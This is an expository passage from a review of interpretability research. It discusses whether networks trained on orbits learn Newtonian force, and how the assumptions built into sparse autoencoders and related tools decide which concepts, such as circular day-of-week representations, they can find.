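In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original network had learned about the force, and that fine-tuning destroyed the evidence. They repeated the experiment, but left the network unchanged and applied a linear probe to it. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning. A linear probe applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network had carried out much of the force calculation.

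Internò and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning, the deeper layers encoded the planet's speed and distance less clearly, but still encoded its mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism is reasonable for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it does not apply to the larger test of the force's strength, for which Vafa and colleagues sampled stars of many different masses.

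Both groups may be right, because Internò and colleagues asked what information the network contains, while Vafa and colleagues asked what it tends to use when it learns something new. If brief fine-tuning can make a network lose information about the planet's speed and distance, the network can't have had a strong inductive bias towards using that information.

The force that Internò and colleagues found was also only approximate. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for at most 83% of the variance in the force, and its average error was about 25%. When they searched for a formula, they got a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass. Newton's law has no leftover term, and the masses multiply $1/r^2$. They acknowledge that their formula is an approximation.

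Their result weakens one of Liu and colleagues' claims. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says that learning the correct model is impossible without the right inductive biases, but this network learned something about the force despite having unrelated bins and a long memory. Liu and colleagues found the poor map in the first layer, and Internò and colleagues found that the force became easier to read in deeper layers, so the network may have computed the distances across successive layers.

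### Whether networks use what they encode

A probe can recover a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) demonstrated this with networks that predict the motion of physical systems. In a network that predicts a pendulum's motion, a linear probe could recover the pendulum's energy with an R-squared of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the part of the network's internal numbers that encoded the energy with the value from a different swing, and ran the network forward one step. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have shifted to match. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For a simulated planet, where the R-squared was 0.80, the correlation was −0.02.

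This happens because the pendulum's next position follows from its current position and speed, so a network can predict it without calculating the energy. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same internal numbers to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which does depend on the energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. The difference between encoding a quantity and using it can matter in practice. In one group of networks that all encoded the relevant quantity perfectly, those that used it more were also more accurate outside the range of their training data.

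The experiment has limits. A network may store the same quantity in several places, so overwriting one copy would understate how much the network uses it. Force also differs from energy because the next position depends on it directly. A network given only two positions probably does use something like the force, but Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not intervene to test this.

Another reason to be cautious about the R-squared of 0.999 is that in Liu and colleagues' data, the Sun never moves and $GM$ is always 1, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A network that transforms its inputs in many ways could contain something close to the force by accident. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network with a context of 100 received the same position and the probe did worse on it. But the fixed Sun and constant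 $GM$ make the task much easier than the original one, where the force also depended on masses that the network had to infer.

### Building in the right assumption

A memory of two steps would have failed on the original data because the stars' masses vary. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star is pulling on it, and the same two positions lead to different third ones around a light star and a heavy star. A network limited to two positions could not express the right prediction, so it would be structurally misspecified. Three exact positions would be enough to calculate the pull, but the original positions were rounded to bins. In one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth from a straight line by roughly the width of one bin, and it shifts Neptune about 900 times less. A network needs a long record to detect so small an effect.

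Liu and colleagues chose a context of 2 because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. They also knew which quantities to look for with their probes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Vafa and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method can test whether a network has learned a particular theory but can't identify what it has learned instead. An astronomer trying to explain Mercury's motion in 1859 would not have known which equation or quantities to look for.

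In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data with a network that represents the bodies and the forces between each pair, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that such assumptions help when they are true but, if imposed too rigidly, can hide the effect a scientist hopes to find.

Changing the training task is a gentler approach. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its predictions of future positions, even though it did not use the extra output to make them. They caution that improving such an output doesn't always improve long-range predictions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World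 Models* (2025) trains a transformer so that its next internal state is predictable from the current one and the next token, which encourages it to keep a compact summary of the past. This method makes no assumptions about physics, and it improved planning and accuracy on other tasks.

### Prediction and discovery

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between predicting and explaining. The later studies make it less stark, because they suggest the network had learned something about the force. The training data also did little to distinguish Newton's account from Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a fixed ellipse. Kepler's description and Newton's law predict the same positions for a planet that follows a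 perfect ellipse, so no amount of such data could favour one over the other.

A network that fits ellipses to these data is therefore right about the orbits it was trained on, but the pattern it has found does not hold in every real system. Kepler's ellipses could not have led Le Verrier to Neptune, because they leave out the planets' pull on one another.

Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that represents forces would work in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. A good test would be to train networks on single planets and then have them predict the motion of two heavy planets that pull on each other. Christou and colleagues tested systems with several planets, but built them by combining separate orbits, so the planets had no effect on one another.

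## Interpretability tools that find only the features they assume

A linear probe, like those in the last section, can only test for a quantity that someone has named in advance, such as force. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a neural network without naming them first. But like the program that turned satellite readings into ozone amounts, a sparse autoencoder has built-in assumptions that affect which concepts it can find.

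### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a network processes a word or a patch of an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a sum of directions from a dictionary that it learns (plus a constant, left out here):

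$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m.$$

The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, but for any one activation nearly all the coefficients $z_i$ are zero, and the rest are positive. A direction and its coefficient make up a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and have found some that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew text. They hope each feature stands for one concept.

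Training minimises

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda R(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as a sum assumes that concepts combine by addition and that each has a fixed direction. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the number or total size of the active coefficients, which assumes that only a few concepts are present at once. Each feature has a single coefficient, so a concept that matches one feature can vary only in strength. This suits a concept like "written in Hebrew" better than one like "day of the week".

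The autoencoder calculates the coefficients by scoring each feature with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then setting most of the scores to zero. The ReLU design removes negative scores, JumpReLU removes those below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ highest. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of design adds assumptions about how the network arranges its concepts.

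### Concepts that the standard designs miss

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a line. A feature active above 1 picks out the third concept, and one active below −1 picks out the first. No single feature can pick out the middle one, because any feature active at 0 is also active at −2 or 2.

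Two features together can isolate the middle concept, since only it activates both "above −1" and "below 1". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU features can isolate a concept only if no other data lie inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. If a network arranges temperatures along a line, for example, no such group, however large, could isolate "extreme temperatures", because mild ones lie between the two ends.

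TopK features compete with one another, so their boundaries are more flexible and suit concepts that lie in different directions from the origin. But TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, which assumes that all concepts have the same dimension (the number of independent ways in which they can vary).

Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data that broke the assumptions. In the first test, each concept was a cluster of points on a plane, and flat boundaries could separate only the clusters far from the centre. They measured the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both.

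The second test used five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ was larger than the concept's dimension. A $k$ large enough for the largest concept would therefore activate more than 120 features for the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active features and explained more than 80% of the variance for nearly all the concepts.

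Hindupur and colleagues then built an alternative called SpaDE, which replaces the scores with distances. Each feature has a prototype, a point $\mathbf{w}_i$ in the space of activations, and the coefficients are

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda \mathbf{d}), \qquad d_i = \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}_i\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how quickly a feature's influence falls with distance. Sparsemax turns the distances into weights that add up to 1 and gives a weight of zero to all but the nearest prototypes. With prototypes at −2, 0 and 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the middle concept activates only the middle feature.

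SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, and with suitable settings it matched the number of active features to each concept's dimension almost perfectly in the second. It also did best on real activations. In a vision network's responses to ten kinds of image, it had features with perfect F1 scores for four kinds, including French horns and petrol pumps.

These results show that the choice of tool can determine whether researchers find a concept. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is a better tool in general, because Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts. A photograph in their set shows a French horn or a petrol pump, not both, whereas a single sentence can mention a colour, a day and a place.

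### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. A sparse autoencoder can learn seven features, each pointing from the centre to one day, and reconstruct every day exactly with one active feature and a coefficient of 1.

The autoencoder's coefficients contain no information about the circle. In the original activations, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. In the coefficients, every day is 1.41 from every other, so shuffling the names of the days would leave all the distances unchanged. Someone who studied the features one at a time would find detectors for Monday, Tuesday and so on, but no evidence that the days form a cycle.

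The autoencoder could instead describe each day by two coordinates, east–west and north–south, which would show its position on the circle. Because coefficients can't be negative, this takes four features, and most days would activate two of them. The reconstruction would again be perfect, but the coefficients would add up to 1.27 on average instead of 1. The seven separate features therefore give a lower training loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives the more general result that penalising each coefficient separately favours using more directions than are needed to span a concept.

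Language models seem to use circles like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) challenged the view that every concept lies along a line. It reported circles for days and months in two language models, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Replacing only the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a model as in effect rotating the circle when asked which day comes five days after Friday. Listing the days as seven unrelated features would leave out the structure that the model uses to find the answer.

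Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds (curved shapes with few dimensions) in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether sparse autoencoders recover them. They recorded activations on sets of prompts. Within each set, the prompts differed mainly in one respect, such as the day, the year or the temperature. The activations for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the shape affected the model's behavior.

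They then trained autoencoders of five designs on 500 million tokens of text and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span each shape, but adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number the shape required. Individual features responded to parts of a shape, such as a single day. Many of the features for years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

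Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern "dilution" because the shape is spread across many overlapping, partly redundant features. In artificial data with known shapes, a compact group of features captured each shape only if the number of active features was neither too small nor too large.

### Why a small error does not reveal the problem

With seven features for seven days, the reconstruction error is zero, so there are no residuals to plot. Both descriptions of the week fit perfectly, and the autoencoder's inductive bias toward fewer and smaller coefficients determines which one it learns.

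A continuous cycle, such as the time of day, does leave some error, but very little. Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle, and that 24 features point to the hours. If the autoencoder uses only the nearest feature each time, the average squared error is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/24)}{4\pi/24} \approx 0.006.$$

The features therefore explain 99.4% of the variance, although each one covers only an hour. In the first section, an R-squared of 0.94 made it easy to miss the error in fitting a straight line to a parabola, and the 24 straight directions here fit a circle even more closely.

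Larger dictionaries may not help either. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a plain circle and found that the autoencoders could keep lowering their loss by using dozens of features to divide the circle into smaller pieces. An autoencoder might therefore use its features to cover a common shape instead of finding rarer concepts. Let $n$ be the number of features that cover a shape, and suppose that the loss on that shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$, while the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the share of features that find a new concept shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single such shape, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

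Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. When they varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped subdividing the shape early. If real activations vary in the same way, the waste may be small. The cycle would still be just as hard to see, because splitting it among a few features can obscure it as much as splitting it among a hundred.

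### Recovering the shape from groups of features

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they preserve the shape, since an accurate reconstruction must keep the arrangement of the activations, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. In the days-of-the-week example, anyone who plotted the seven directions together would see the circle. But it is hard to know which seven to plot from a dictionary of perhaps 32,768.

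Bhalla and colleagues look for groups using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. They fit

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often each feature is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the rest. The seven days would have strongly negative values of $J_{ij}$, because a date that falls on Monday can't fall on Tuesday. A group can therefore stand out even though its members are never active together.

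In a small test with three features each for days, colours and temperatures, this method separated the groups well, while comparing the features' directions did not. On a full dictionary it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which represented degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues also found that autoencoders of different designs had rather different features, but those features gave similar coordinates for the same shape.

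Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, and it has trouble when one feature responds to several concepts. Grouping also requires distinguishing features that share a concept from features whose concepts merely occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested this in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* with 128 artificial concepts, half of them lines and half curved shapes. The best single feature recovered 36% of a concept's variance on average. Two other grouping methods raised this to 60% and 65% when the concepts occurred independently, which is rare in ordinary text, but to only 41% and 59% when some tended to occur together.

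Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a different defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that many single features are real building blocks of the network's activations. If so, larger dictionaries should keep the features found in smaller dictionaries and add rarer features. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. This is good evidence that the features are not arbitrary. But separate detectors for Monday and Tuesday could be just as stable, so stability does not show that a feature is a complete concept rather than a piece of one.

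The autoencoder preserves the information about the shape, but this achieves little, because that information was already in the original activations and the autoencoder was meant to make it easier to see. Reading the features separately can also lead to mistakes when someone tries to control a model. If an engineer adds the "Tuesday" direction to an activation for Monday, the result points between the two days but lies 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. The network may never have produced an activation there. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason changing a single feature often has weak or unpredictable effects.

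### Tools with other assumptions

SpaDE can follow curved shapes because its prototypes can sit anywhere along them. But its weights add up to 1, so each reconstruction is an average of prototypes, which is a poor way to represent several concepts at once. Suppose a sentence can mention any of seven days and any of ten colours. A dictionary that adds directions needs 17 of them, while one that relies on the nearest prototype needs 70, one for every combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, prototypes that cover such combinations cannot lie close to the shape of either concept. Researchers including two of SpaDE's designers, Fel and Lubana, reported that it explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations.

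Block-sparse featurizers are a newer alternative that still adds features together. They divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions and limit how many blocks are active, but the coefficients within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. One block can then represent the whole circle of days, and its coefficients give the position on the circle. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on artificial sums of lines and curved shapes. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of a concept's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder.

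Those data rested on the same assumptions as the tool, so a good result was likely. A more informative test used InceptionV1, an image network in which individual neurons respond to curves at particular angles. A standard autoencoder also divided the angles among many features, while one block covered the full 360 degrees. The block also helped explain an older finding that some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. It contained a second pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, and those neurons seem to read from that pattern.

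Blocks can also fail to isolate a concept. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests on artificial concepts, blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, whether or not the concepts occurred together, and did better than any grouping method. But some concepts still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. Preventing overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision networks, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a concept.

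Every block in the standard version is also the same size, much as every TopK activation has the same number of features. When blocks had three directions, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that up to three unrelated one-dimensional concepts shared a block. They also tried mixing block sizes, which could have achieved a lower loss, but none of their four training methods learned to match concepts to blocks of the right size.

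Larger blocks always reduce reconstruction error, so that error can't be used to choose the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation, including the bits that specify which parts of the dictionary are active. Choosing 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits, while choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78. Larger blocks therefore need fewer bits to specify what is active, but they need more coefficients. For a large vision network, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. This method lets the data influence the choice, but only among the forms researchers decided to compare.

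More flexible tools have different problems. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses polynomials to describe curved shapes without fixing their form in advance, but warns that unlimited flexibility leads to trivial solutions that explain nothing. Other researchers train a second neural network to describe a model's activations. *Sky sphere representation in language models* notes that such tools are not restricted to straight lines but are themselves opaque.

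Interpretability tools can't avoid assumptions, but some assumptions are easier to check than others. Researchers can test a tool on artificial data to see which shapes it would miss, and change a network's activations to see whether a shape affects the network's behavior. Both checks work best when someone already suspects what the shape is. Bhalla and colleagues could test for the circle of days because they knew to write prompts about different days.
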